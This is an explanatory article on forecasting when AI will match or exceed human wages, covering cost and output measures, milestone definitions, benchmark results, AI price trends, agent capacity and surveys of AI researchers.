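# When AI will match or exceed human wages: forecast dates and how to judge them

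## What it means for AI to match or exceed human wages

A forecast about AI and human wages is an estimate of when artificial intelligence will do paid work as cheaply as people do, or earn as much as people do. Most other forecasts about advanced AI use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means a system that can do any mental work people can do but has no agreed definition. Comparing AI with wages is one way to avoid that problem, because wages are numbers that employers already use to make decisions.

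Wage parity also matters for economic growth, which depends partly on the number of workers. A country can't double its population every year, but it may be able to double its stock of AI chips. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, puts this at the core of the argument that AI could drive explosive growth. That argument requires AI that can replace workers at a price somebody will pay, so the date of wage parity is worth forecasting.

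### Dates come with probabilities

A timeline forecast estimates when a described state of affairs, called the milestone, will first occur. For each year, the forecaster gives a probability that the milestone will have occurred by then. The median date is the year when that probability reaches 50%. Most careful forecasts also give a range, often the years when it reaches 25% and 75%.

The blogger Scott Alexander published a forecast in this form in *My AI Opinions* in June 2026. Alexander gives a 25% chance that AI will be intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, a 50% chance by 2034 and a 75% chance by 2045. The remaining 25% covers later dates and the possibility that it never happens. Alexander also describes a single most likely scenario, in which AI reaches this milestone in 2031. Reports of the forecast can therefore correctly give either 2031, the date in that scenario,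 or 2034, the median.

A median forecast of 2034 puts half of the probability after that year, so the forecast isn't wrong just because 2034 passes without the milestone. One missed median is weak evidence about a forecaster, but a series of them is much stronger evidence.

Some questions ask when the milestone will arrive, assuming that it ever does. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance that it ever arrives and a median date of 2045 if it does. The overall probability that it arrives by 2045 is then half of 70%, or 35%. The forecaster's unconditional median, the year by which the overall probability reaches 50%, is later, so 2045 is not directly comparable with someone else's unconditional median.

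### Three measures of "human wages"

People who talk about AI earning some multiple of human wages can have at least three quantities in mind:

- The cost ratio is what it costs to have AI do a piece of work, divided by what a person earns for the same work. Below 1, AI is the cheaper option.
- The output multiple is the market value of what one AI agent produces in an hour, divided by a person's hourly wage. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision.)
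- The wage-bill ratio is the total yearly revenue from AI, divided by the total yearly pay of human workers.

Lower is better for the cost ratio and higher is better for the other two measures, so "five times human wages" can describe either a very expensive AI or a very productive one.

An agent that does a $60-an-hour job for $12 an hour has a cost ratio of 12/60, or 0.2. If it works at human speed and buyers still pay the going rate of $60 for an hour's worth of work, its output multiple is 1 and its owner keeps the other $48. The wage-bill ratio applies to a whole economy. In an economy with 10 million workers, each earning $60 an hour for 2,000 hours a year, wages would total $1.2 trillion. If 200 million hours' worth of AI work sold for $60 an hour that year, AI revenue would be $12 billion and the wage-bill ratio would be 0.01.

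So the same agent in the same year scores 0.2, 1 and 0.01. The table below shows the imaginary economy over time. All the figures are invented, and human pay stays fixed for simplicity. A "work-hour" is the amount of work a person does in an hour.

| Year | Cost of a work-hour from AI | Price buyers pay for it | Work-hours one agent does per hour | Work-hours AI sells in the year | Cost ratio | Output multiple | Wage-bill ratio |
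|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $48 | $60 | 0.5 | 20 million | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| 4 | $12 | $60 | 1 | 200 million | 0.2 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 8 | $6 | $30 | 4 | 8 billion | 0.1 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 13 | $4 | $10 | 4 | 120 billion | 0.07 | 0.67 | 1 |

AI "matches human wages" in year 1 by the cost ratio, in year 4 by the output multiple and in year 13 by the wage-bill ratio. In the last row, where AI as a whole earns as much as the human workforce, competition has pushed the price of AI work so low that a single agent's hourly output is again worth less than a person's hourly wage. At that price, AI has to do six times as much work as all humans to earn the same total.

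Real figures also show that AI can be very cheap at a task and still add up to very little beside the world's workers. GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of 2025, could do some debugging tasks that take a software engineer an hour. Epoch AI put the engineer's pay for that hour at $50 to $100 and the model's cost at $1 to $10, a cost ratio of 0.01 to 0.2. In the same piece, it estimated that OpenAI had the hardware to run about 7 million "digital workers" on tasks that AI could already do, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The world workforce is about a hundred times larger than the central estimate.

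The output multiple is the hardest of the three to determine, because it depends on a price that AI itself will change. In *Why compute might get 10x more expensive*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel considers a true human-level AI software engineer that runs on one H100, a widely used AI chip. He estimates that, at the market rate for engineers, the chip should rent for over $250,000 a year, about 15 times its 2026 spot price. At the spot price, the AI engineer's cost ratio would be about 1/15, or 0.07. But if everyone who wants such an engineer bids for the same chips, the rent rises towards $250,000 and the cost ratio rises towards 1, even though the AI's capabilities haven't changed.

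Patel raises the objection that an engineer's work might no longer be worth $250,000 once there were 10 million extra engineers, but is not sure that it holds. Economists generally find that skilled immigration does not lower wages in the long run, though a shock this large and fast might be different. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), an economic model of firms that employ both people and AI, gives a reason to expect the price of such work to fall. Human expertise can command a premium because it is scarce. Anyone with enough computing power can copy an AI's abilities, and in the model this removes the premium.

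These two views are compatible because they assume different supplies of chips. Patel thinks AI companies' computing power is growing about threefold a year, too slowly to offset the rising usefulness of each chip, but expects computing to become cheap again later. If so, the output multiple will rise for some years and then fall, much as it does in the table.

### What a milestone has to fix

Even after choosing one of the three measures, differences in definition and wording can move the forecast date by decades. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the policy research organisation RAND, cite a large survey of AI researchers. The median date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers was 2047. The median for the full automation of every occupation was 2116, 69 years later,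 although the two descriptions sound nearly alike. The report adds that even with a single definition, the framing of the question can shift estimates by 10 to 15 years.

The most obvious choice in defining the milestone is which tasks count. Nils Nilsson, one of the founding researchers of AI, illustrated a test of machine intelligence in his lecture slides with jobs that include computer programmer, receptionist, and maid and housekeeping cleaner. A milestone that includes housekeeping requires good robots, unlike one limited to desk work. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) leaves out motor skills and says that its measure does not directly predict automation.

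The share of tasks that AI must take over also matters. AI Impacts (2014), a project that studies AI forecasting, points out that if a few diners will always prefer a human waiter, "AI replaces people in every job" may never come true, even when hardly anyone still waits tables.

The comparison also depends on task length. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord calculated hourly rates for AI agents from a chart by METR, an organisation that measures how long a task such agents can complete. He divided the cost of each task by the time a human would need for it, and compared the result with $120 an hour for a human software engineer. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and about $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, so its cost ratio rose from 0.11 to 1 solely because the tasks were longer. Another OpenAI model, o3, cost $350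 an hour on tasks at the limit of its ability, and it failed half of those. A buyer who pays for every attempt would therefore pay twice as much per finished task. Ord suspects that the prices behind the OpenAI figures were several times too high, so the dollar amounts are less reliable than the rise with task length.

The date also depends on which worker AI is compared with, since an average bookkeeper is easier to match than the best one in the firm. Quality and price also trade off. AI Impacts asks what to say if AI replaces every hairdresser with haircuts that are slightly worse but far cheaper. Under a strict "as good as a human" standard, the milestone would still be in the future even though no hairdressers were left in work. Alexander's *My AI Opinions*, which offers one person's view of how much the standard moves the date, gives a 50% chance that fewer than four years separate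 AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs from AI that is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields. If Alexander is right, going from matching an ordinary professional to matching an excellent one should take less time than that.

Wages also change. Suppose that in 2032 an agent can do an hour of human work for $50. It has passed parity with a 2025 wage of $60, but not with the 2032 wage if competition from AI has pushed that down to $40. Inflation has the opposite effect, because it raises pay and makes the same $50 cheaper by comparison each year. Geography matters as much, because an agent that undercuts a programmer in San Francisco may cost several times what a programmer earns in Lagos. A usable milestone therefore has to specify the year, the currency and the labour market.

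The forecast date shifts more depending on whether it refers to what AI could do or what it is actually doing. The best-known survey question on machines that outdo human workers includes the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption." Alexander forecasts adoption separately, as the "diffusion gap" between when AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and when it actually does half of them. *My AI Opinions* gives a 25% chance that the gap is under three years and a 50% chance that it is under ten. Medians do not strictly add, but a median of 2034 for the capability and a gap of up to ten years suggest a date for actual use around the early 2040s.

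"Possible" is also ambiguous about cost. An AI that replicated a person for ten billion dollars a year would be a major scientific achievement, but it would not threaten anyone's job. Grace (2015), in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI*, warned that such an AI could plausibly arrive years before one that costs as much as a human, and that people tend to imagine the two arriving together because they lack separate words for them.

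Finally, a cost ratio can use either the price that a customer pays or the cost of running the model (its inference cost). The venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz reports in *Observations about agent pricing* that where labour is short, some sellers charge 75%, 85% or even 100% of a human salary for an AI agent. Tunguz invests in software companies and gives no data, so this is only anecdotal evidence that prices can approach or match human pay. Patel estimates in *Why compute might get 10x more expensive* that Anthropic, another leading AI company, probably keeps more than 80% of what it charges for running its Fable model after paying for the computing. At an 80% margin, work that costs $12 to run sells for $60. If a human is also paid $60 for that work, the cost ratio is 1 using the customer's price and 0.2 using inference cost. A milestone of "one fifth of human pay" would then already be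 met on inference cost, but might be years away on price. Inference cost also leaves out the expense of training the model, which somebody has to recover.

### How older definitions hold up

Definitions of advanced AI in terms of paid work go back at least two decades. We can judge how good they are as forecasting targets by the sensible standards in *Toward Better AI Milestones*, a post on the blog Second Thoughts. A milestone should be clear and easy to evaluate, and reaching it should mean a real effect on the economy. It should concern the thing we care about rather than an easier stand-in, and there should be no trivial or silly way to satisfy it.

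Milestones are often met in silly ways. In 1984 a publisher brought out *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed*, a book by a simple program called Racter. The book was 120 pages of amusing nonsense, but it would have met the milestone "first published book by an AI".

Milestones about real work avoid most of this, but they have a flaw of their own, which *Toward Better AI Milestones* calls self-pollution. Many software projects keep a public list of problems that need fixing. If we measure AI by the share of those problems it can fix, the share will stay close to zero however good AI becomes, because people will use AI to fix whatever it can and those problems will leave the list. Paid work changes in the same way, as jobs shift towards whatever AI cannot yet do. One partial remedy is to count the finished work that AI did instead of the open work it could do. Another is to keep using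 the list of jobs from a particular year.

In 2005 Nilsson proposed an "employment test" to replace the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. His test would measure progress by the fraction of human jobs "that can be acceptably performed by machines" (quoted in *Unsocial Intelligence*, 2024). According to MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013), he then weakened the condition so that machines need only be capable of automating the jobs, partly because many of today's jobs will disappear anyway, as buggy whip making did.

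MIRI, a research institute concerned with advanced AI, suggested making the employment test concrete with a fixed list of important jobs and a vocational exam for each. This would make the test clear, but passing an exam is only a proxy for being able to do the job. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, could pass the bar exam but lacked much of what a practising lawyer needs, such as a dependable memory. For anyone interested in wages, the employment test has a worse gap, which is that it ignores cost. An AI employee that cost ten billion dollars would still pass.

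Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, has a test that takes price into account, which *Pathways to AGI* (2026) describes as an "Economic Turing Test". An AI agent does a job without revealing what it is, and passes if the employer decides to hire it. Mann's threshold for "transformative AI" is a pass in 50% of jobs, weighted by money, so that well-paid and numerous occupations count for more. Employers usually consider price when hiring, so a pass is evidence of an acceptable price as well as skill. It does not show what the agent costs to run, however, and a company could help its agent pass by selling it at a heavy loss.

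OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition concerns the real economy and is hard to satisfy with a stunt, but it is ambiguous. "Most" could mean most hours, most pay or most occupations, "outperform" could mean better, faster or cheaper, and the definition doesn't specify which humans. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) argues that unstated parameters like these largely determine whether a system counts as AGI under a given definition. The paper tests the claim that current systems already qualify against several families of definitions, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. Current systems qualify under the definitions based on task performance, but not under those based on levels of capability, psychometric tests or how efficiently a system learns new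 skills. The economic definitions give no verdict without evidence that AI is actually substituting for labour.

For a while, OpenAI and its main investor, Microsoft, had a definition of AGI that looked more precise. Their contract gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's technology only until AGI arrived, which the companies defined as about $100 billion in profits, according to press reports from December 2024. Accounts differ on how this fitted with the charter. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* presents the profits as an addition to the requirement that AI outperform people at most commercially valuable work. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, reads the contract as making profit the whole definition.

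The reported condition was to have systems capable of earning a given sum. Actual earnings would be easy to check, but whether systems have the ability to earn that much is still a matter of opinion. In October 2025 the companies handed verification to an independent expert panel, and in April 2026 they announced terms that, as Willison reads them, end the clause.

The profit threshold fails as a milestone for wages because profit doesn't track how much human work AI does. If a billion people each left OpenAI $20 of profit a year for a chatbot that did nobody's job, the company would reach $100 billion in five years. If instead several companies sold equally good AI workers and competed the price down to the cost of the chips, machines could take over half the world's office work with hardly any profit anywhere.

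None of these definitions fixes all the choices above, and no large survey includes a question about when AI will earn a stated multiple of a human wage. The closest question is in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports forecasts from a repeated panel of experts and trained forecasters. Its definition of AGI requires an inference cost of no more than five times that of equivalent human labour. This ceiling on the cost ratio is generous, since an AI could meet it while being five times as expensive as the worker. The survey question about machines that do every task more cheaply than people sets the ceiling at 1. Neither question covers what AI earns, so anyone who wants a date for the output multiple or the wage-bill ratio has to work it out from prices, revenues and trends.

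## Measuring what AI work costs and earns today

The list price of AI work leaves out two things that a buyer also pays for: attempts that fail, and the time people spend checking the results. A cost ratio that counts both is

cost ratio = (price per attempt + cost of human review) ÷ success rate ÷ human pay for the task

Dividing the cost per attempt by the success rate accounts for failed attempts. If one attempt in four succeeds, a buyer needs four attempts on average for each finished piece of work, and someone has to check all four.

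OpenAI has published figures from its own research division that we can use to try out the formula. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November report on how its researchers use coding agents, gives a success rate of 79% for monitoring training runs (watching for trouble while a model trains) and 25% for writing inference code, the software that runs finished models. In October, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices. According to the Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), the agents ran for 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day. That works out at about $53 for each hour an agent runs. This figure is rough and quite possibly too low, because it divides median spending by what looks like average running time, and a few heavy users pull average spending far above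 the median.

The human in this example is a hypothetical researcher paid $400,000 a year, or about $200 an hour. Antena 3's *Ce salarii au angajații OpenAI* lists base salaries of $245,000 to $685,000 for OpenAI's AI researchers, from US visa filings. In the example, each task takes the researcher three hours, and the agent also runs for three hours. Checking takes 15 minutes for the monitoring and an hour for the code.

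| | Monitoring training runs | Writing inference code |
|---|---|---|
| Price per attempt | $160 | $160 |
| Human review per attempt | $50 | $200 |
| Success rate | 79% | 25% |
| Cost per success | $266 | $1,440 |
| Human pay for the task | $600 | $600 |
| Cost ratio | 0.44 | 2.4 |

Both tasks would have a cost ratio of 0.27 if we counted only the price per attempt. When we include failures and checking, the agent costs less than half as much as the researcher on one task and more than twice as much on the other. The task lengths and review times are invented, but the gap between the two success rates is real and would produce a large difference in the cost ratios under most reasonable assumptions.

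In the second column, the buyer would lose money even if the agent were free. Each success would still need four hours of checking, so the buyer would spend $800 of a researcher's time to save $600 of it.

The formula assumes that each new attempt is as likely to work as the last, but an agent that fails a task once will often fail it again for the same reason. In that case, a sensible buyer would let the agent try once and give the tasks it fails to a person. The average cost is then the price of one attempt, plus the review, plus the person's pay for the tasks the agent fails. That gives $336 for the monitoring and $810 for the code, or cost ratios of 0.56 and 1.35.

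By both ways of counting, AI saves money only when the attempt and the review together cost less than the success rate times the human's pay. If a human would be paid $600 for a task and the AI succeeds 25% of the time, the attempt and review must cost less than $150 in total.

The formula also assumes that the reviewer catches every failure. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct, so the real cost of a low success rate is probably higher than the table shows. OpenAI's success rates come from tasks its staff chose to hand over. As the models improve, staff may hand over harder tasks, and the rates would understate the improvement.

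### Two tests on professional work

Success rates at one AI company are weak evidence about the rest of the economy. Two benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for comparing AI systems) are designed to cover a wider range of paid work, and their results differ greatly.

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects, such as 3D models, floor plans, animated adverts, data analysis and web apps. An agent gets the client's brief and files and has to deliver the whole project. Human evaluators compare its work with what a paid professional delivered for the same brief. The score, called the automation rate, is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page lists 240 projects in 23 fields, which took professionals over 6,000 hours in total. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives their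 combined value as $144,000. An average project therefore took a freelancer about 25 hours and paid about $600, or $24 an hour.

When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the latest scores as 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, dates the new results to July 2026 and gives the top score as 16.1%, a small discrepancy that also appears in other press reports.

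The Center gave each agent up to 24 hours per project, a computer with over 30 professional programs, and a second agent to criticise its drafts. It capped spending at $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, whose prices are higher. Fable 5 succeeds on 15.8% of projects, which are worth $600 on average, so a client who tried it on every project would save roughly $95 per project before the costs of the attempt and the checking. That is less than its $150 cap. For Opus 4.8 the saving would be about $50, which equals its cap and leaves nothing for checking. Most projects finished below the cap, so actual costs were lower, and a client who sent every project to an AI first would be somewhere near breaking even.

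A client who could predict which projects Fable 5 would complete successfully would do far better by sending it only those. Each $600 job would then cost at most $150, a cost ratio of 0.25 before checking. Much of the present economic value of agents therefore depends on people knowing what to give them, and a project's length is a poor guide. The Center found that an agent's success rate on the index does not fall as the human completion time rises. For example, current models fail at transcribing music, which a skilled person can do quickly, but they can make some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours.

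The Center also tried to make checking cheap by replacing its human evaluators with an AI judge. It tuned the judge on older models until its overall pass rate matched the human one, then applied it to two newer models. The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.3% for human evaluators, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3%, though it ranked the models in nearly the right order. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom, made with an image generator, alongside a crude and malformed 3D model. A judge has to open the 3D file to catch that, and AI systems are still weak at operating this kind of software. So for work like this, the review term in the formula still has to be priced at human wages.

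AI does much better on GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks. The tasks cover 44 occupations and come from professionals with an average of 14 years of experience. Human raters compare an AI's answer with a professional's answer to the same task and pick the better one. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* reports that raters preferred the best model in OpenAI's first results, Claude Opus 4.1, in 47% of cases. According to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), GPT-5.2 had matched the experts by February 2026, and Claude Opus 4.6 had probably passed them. By comparison, Opus 4.6 scored 4.17% on the Remote Labor Index.

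The same model was about as good as a professional on one test and failed some 96% of the projects on the other. Differences in the tasks probably explain more of this gap than the scoring does, since both tests have people compare AI work with a professional's. Windfall Trust points out that GDPval's instructions are detailed and come with reference files, whereas the freelance briefs are as vague as real clients make them. A GDPval task also requires little information beyond what it provides. In an ordinary job, somebody has to work out what the client wants, find the relevant files and decide what a good result would look like. GDPval did much of that work before the AI started, and a buyer would have to pay a person to do it.

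The 15.8% figure is probably too low as an estimate of the share of remote work that AI can do. Much of the Remote Labor Index is visual and requires specialist software, which is where agents do worst, while an economy-wide average would include a lot of office work that looks more like GDPval. But both tests may still overstate what AI can do. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, argue that even the freelance projects are well defined and self-contained compared with a whole job, so a high score on either test would not mean that AI could do the job from end to end.

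Epoch AI has tested agents more directly by giving them its own staff's work. In the February piece, a staff writer gave Claude Opus 4.5 the data for an article the writer had already published and asked it to write the article. After two rounds of feedback and about forty comments, the draft still had so many small errors that the writer would rather have started again. In the formula, this counts as a large review cost followed by a failure. Another task was to copy a finished article into two websites, which takes a person about two hours. One agent did part of this but made up the footnotes.

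Models have improved much since then, but Epoch AI got a similar overall result in November 2026. It gave real tasks from its own work to six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the two strongest on its general index of AI capabilities. According to *Our latest work*, none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

GDPval scores are still somewhat related to real use. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence*, published in December 2026, compared 19 kinds of business department, such as engineering and marketing. Departments where GPT-5.6 had improved more on GDPval tended to shift more of their requests to the most capable models. The correlation was 0.34, which accounts for about 12% of the variation. A forecaster who uses GDPval scores to predict job automation is relying on a real but weak relationship.

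### Old abilities get cheaper while new ones cost more

The price of AI at a fixed level of performance is falling fast. Emberson and Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill, and found that it fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, give an example. In January 2025 a new OpenAI model could score 75% on a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model matched that score for $0.0004 a question.

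A price trend can be converted into a forecast date. If the ratio of AI cost to human cost falls 13-fold a year, it takes ln(R)/ln(13) years to fall from R to 1. For a system that costs five times as much as a human, that is 1.61/2.56, or 0.63 years, about seven and a half months.

The rate varies by subject. It was 7- to 10-fold a year for games and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics. It also slows with time. Roodman and Bye report a rate of 75-fold a year when a level of performance is new and only 4.7-fold two years later. They suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. The table compares the average rate with the slow one.

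| Starting cost ratio | Time to parity at 13-fold a year | Time to parity at 4.7-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.5 months | 12.5 months |
| 20 | 14 months | 23 months |
| 100 | 22 months | 36 months |

If these rates applied to paid work, an AI worker that started at a hundred times human cost would reach parity within three years. A forecast for AI that costs up to five times as much as a person, as in the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI, would differ by only about a year from a forecast for AI at parity. The date when AI first becomes able to do the work would matter much more than its price on that date.

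Paid work may not follow the trend so neatly. The benchmarks consist of short problems with definite answers, and a small, cheap model can match an older one on such problems while being worse at open-ended work. Companies may also tune their models to well-known benchmarks. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* reports that the study discusses this "benchmark-maxxing", though such tuning can't explain the whole fall in prices. The article also notes that the study tracks prices, and that the cost of producing the AI need not fall at the same rate.

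The most important reason is checking.

Cheaper AI lowers only the price per attempt, while the cost of human review stays the same. Suppose a system has a cost ratio of 5, of which checking accounts for 0.5. To reach a ratio of 1, the AI's part has to fall from 4.5 to 0.5, which takes about ten months if prices fall 13-fold a year. If checking alone costs as much as the human's pay, as in the inference-code example, cheaper AI never brings the ratio down to 1. Only a higher success rate or quicker checking can do that.

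In the talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Ben Cottier describes how the best results are getting more expensive to produce, even as any fixed level of performance quickly gets cheaper. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, do better the more a user spends on running them. Ord calculated that GPT-5 cost about nine times as much per hour on two-hour tasks as on 45-minute ones, which shows how steeply costs can rise near the limit of what a model can do.

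Newer figures point the same way. Fable 5 needed three times the budget of the other models for its record score on the Remote Labor Index. OpenAI's researchers also seem to be paying more per hour of agent work. Mink, in *OpenAI opens the books on its AI research intern*, reports that by mid-August the median researcher's usage had passed $600 a day and agents were running for 3.1 workdays per human workday. That is about $24 per agent hour, and by October the figure was $53. Both figures mix medians with averages, so the doubling is only suggestive. But OpenAI released its GPT-6 models between the two dates, and a move to a more expensive model would explain the increase.

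Meta has not launched Muse, its always-on consumer agent, worldwide because it is "very compute-intensive to run", its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said on an earnings call. Hindustan Times' *Big tech wants everyone to use an AI agent* reports that he expects Muse to become more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. That improvement would be close to Epoch AI's trend.

The two trends are compatible because one tracks the cost of a fixed ability over time and the other tracks the cost of the newest systems. A forecast of wage parity should take its starting cost ratio from the newest and most expensive systems, since they will be the first to do the work. The falling-price trend applies from then on. Combining the cost of today's cheap models with the ability of the newest ones would give a date that is too early.

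### What OpenAI's researchers would give up for their agents

Few organisations have as much access to AI agents as OpenAI, so its researchers' use of them is some of the best evidence of what agents are worth to skilled people. The median researcher's usage rose from $1,500 a day in September to $2,400 in October, and usage at the 90th percentile rose from $11,000 to $23,000.

A researcher in the middle of the salary range in the visa filings earns a base salary of about $1,900 per working day. The median researcher's agent usage is therefore worth more than that salary. But OpenAI pays much of its compensation in shares, worth about $1.5 million per employee on average, according to Antena 3. Including an average share award, the same researcher earns about $7,900 a day. Median usage is then about 30% of pay, and usage at the 90th percentile is about three times pay.

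The $2,400 a day values the agents' usage at list prices, which OpenAI does not pay, so it doesn't measure what the agents cost the company or what they are worth. If OpenAI kept 80% of what it charges, as Patel estimates for one of Anthropic's models, $2,400 of usage would cost it $480 to run. But if computing power is so scarce that OpenAI has to turn away paying customers to serve its own staff, the full cost, including those lost sales, could still be close to $2,400.

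A customer who pays $2,400 out of a budget presumably expects at least that much value in return. Researchers whose employer provides the agents have much less reason to limit their use. They can leave an agent running overnight on an idea that will probably fail, and the metered total still includes the whole run.

OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. The sample was 101 research staff, according to iXBT.

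The headcount answer gives a crude estimate of the output multiple. If six people with agents get as much done as ten without, each of the six produces 1.67 times as much as before, so the agents add 0.67 of a researcher's output for each person. Agents run for a total of 5.7 workdays per researcher each day, so one agent-hour adds about 0.12 hours' worth of a researcher's output. That is worth about $27 at base salary, or about $115 with shares included. The list price of $53 falls between the two.

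The output multiple of about 0.1 is measured against the pay of some of the best-paid employees in the world. Against an ordinary wage, the same $27 to $115 an hour would give a much higher multiple, perhaps above 1.

The estimate is only a rough guide to the order of magnitude. People who like a tool may exaggerate what they would give up for it, especially when they won't have to follow through. A team that had to cut 40% of its members would cut the least useful first, so it would lose less than 40% of its output, and the agents' true contribution would be smaller than the estimate implies. However, the figure is an average over all the hours that agents run, and the first few hours a day are probably worth far more than the last few.

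### How many agents the chips can run

Epoch AI has estimated how many agents the world's AI chips could support, counting chips made from 2025 through 2027, many of which do not exist yet. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) used projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the component that currently limits AI chip production, to estimate how many chips manufacturers could make. They then multiplied that number by how many agents each chip can run at once.

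Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that 33 million to 171 million agents could run the most capable models at the same time. An agent can work all 168 hours of the week, as many hours as 4.2 full-time employees. Together, the agents would match the hours of about 140 million to 700 million people, compared with about 100 million knowledge workers in the United States. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper and more efficient model, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents, matching the hours of 8 billion full-time employees.

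This supply is growing quickly. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026) found that the capacity to run agents grew nearly twice as much as raw computing power, because memory and the connections between chips also affect how many agents a chip can serve.

Li and Bye's revenue calculation implies a price per agent-hour. They estimate that if a fifth of this computing power served paying customers at current list prices, it would bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. A fifth of the agents, running all year, would work between 58 billion and 300 billion hours. Dividing revenue by hours gives about $9 to $92 per agent-hour, depending on which ends of the ranges are paired. The $53 from OpenAI's usage figures lies inside that range. At an 80% margin, an agent-hour sold at those prices would cost roughly $2 to $18 to run.

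List prices for an hour of a top agent's time are already in the same range as the hourly pay of many workers in rich countries. But an agent may do in ten minutes what takes a person a day, or run all night and produce nothing usable, so a forecaster has to account for the agent's success rate and the cost of reviewing its work before comparing its price with a wage.

OpenAI's researchers, who are unusually good at using agents, each run about 5.7 agent-workdays per day. If every supervisor in the economy managed as many, about 25 million to 120 million people would be needed to direct and check agents doing the work of 140 million to 700 million full-time workers. The upper figure is larger than the total number of American knowledge workers. Li and Bye leave open whether demand will grow fast enough to employ all these agents. If it doesn't, the price of an agent-hour would fall towards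 its running cost.

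## Reading surveys of AI researchers

Prices and success rates show what AI work costs now, but setting a date takes a forecast, and the researchers who build AI are an obvious group to ask. AI Impacts surveyed them in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024, using nearly the same questions each time. Two of the questions include a wage test, because they are about when machines will do things "more cheaply" than people. In the latest round, the answers to the two were 56 years apart.

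AI Impacts invites everyone it can reach who has recently published at certain leading AI conferences and journals, rather than picking experts by reputation. It used two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in the first two rounds and has used six venues since. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that in 2023 AI Impacts found email addresses for 92% of the authors, and that 15% of the people it contacted took part.

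The results of the December 2024 survey came out only in September 2026. Portfolio, a Hungarian business news site, reports that AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and got 2,052 responses, a rate of 10%. Removing people invited by mistake left 1,580 respondents. The table's dates come from Portfolio for that round and from Grace and colleagues for the earlier rounds. The numbers of respondents come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. HLMI is high-level machine intelligence and FAOL is full automation of labour.

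| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI by | 50% chance of FAOL by | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | after 2121 | over 60 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

(Some reports give 2059 for HLMI in the 2022 survey. AI Impacts later made small changes to its code and data cleaning, which moved the date by a year.)

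### What the two questions ask

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is achieved when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better ...". Full automation of labor (FAOL) is achieved when the same is true of every occupation. Both definitions exclude anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. For both, respondents are asked to consider what is feasible rather than what employers adopt.

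"More cheaply" means a cost ratio below 1, but the rest of the wording makes HLMI much harder to reach than wage parity. The machine has to be better than the worker as well as cheaper. "Unaided" rules out the human review that makes up much of the cost of AI work today. "Every task" means that an AI that did 95% of the world's paid work at a tenth of the human cost would still not qualify. If the respondents took the definition literally, they must expect parity on most work sometime before 2042.

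The same survey also covers 39 specific tasks, such as folding laundry or building a payment-processing website, without comparing AI's cost to human wages. A task counts as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could, if it chose, get AI to do it within a year. A lab could meet that standard at a thousand times the cost of a human, so the dates for these tasks are little help in predicting when AI will match human wages.

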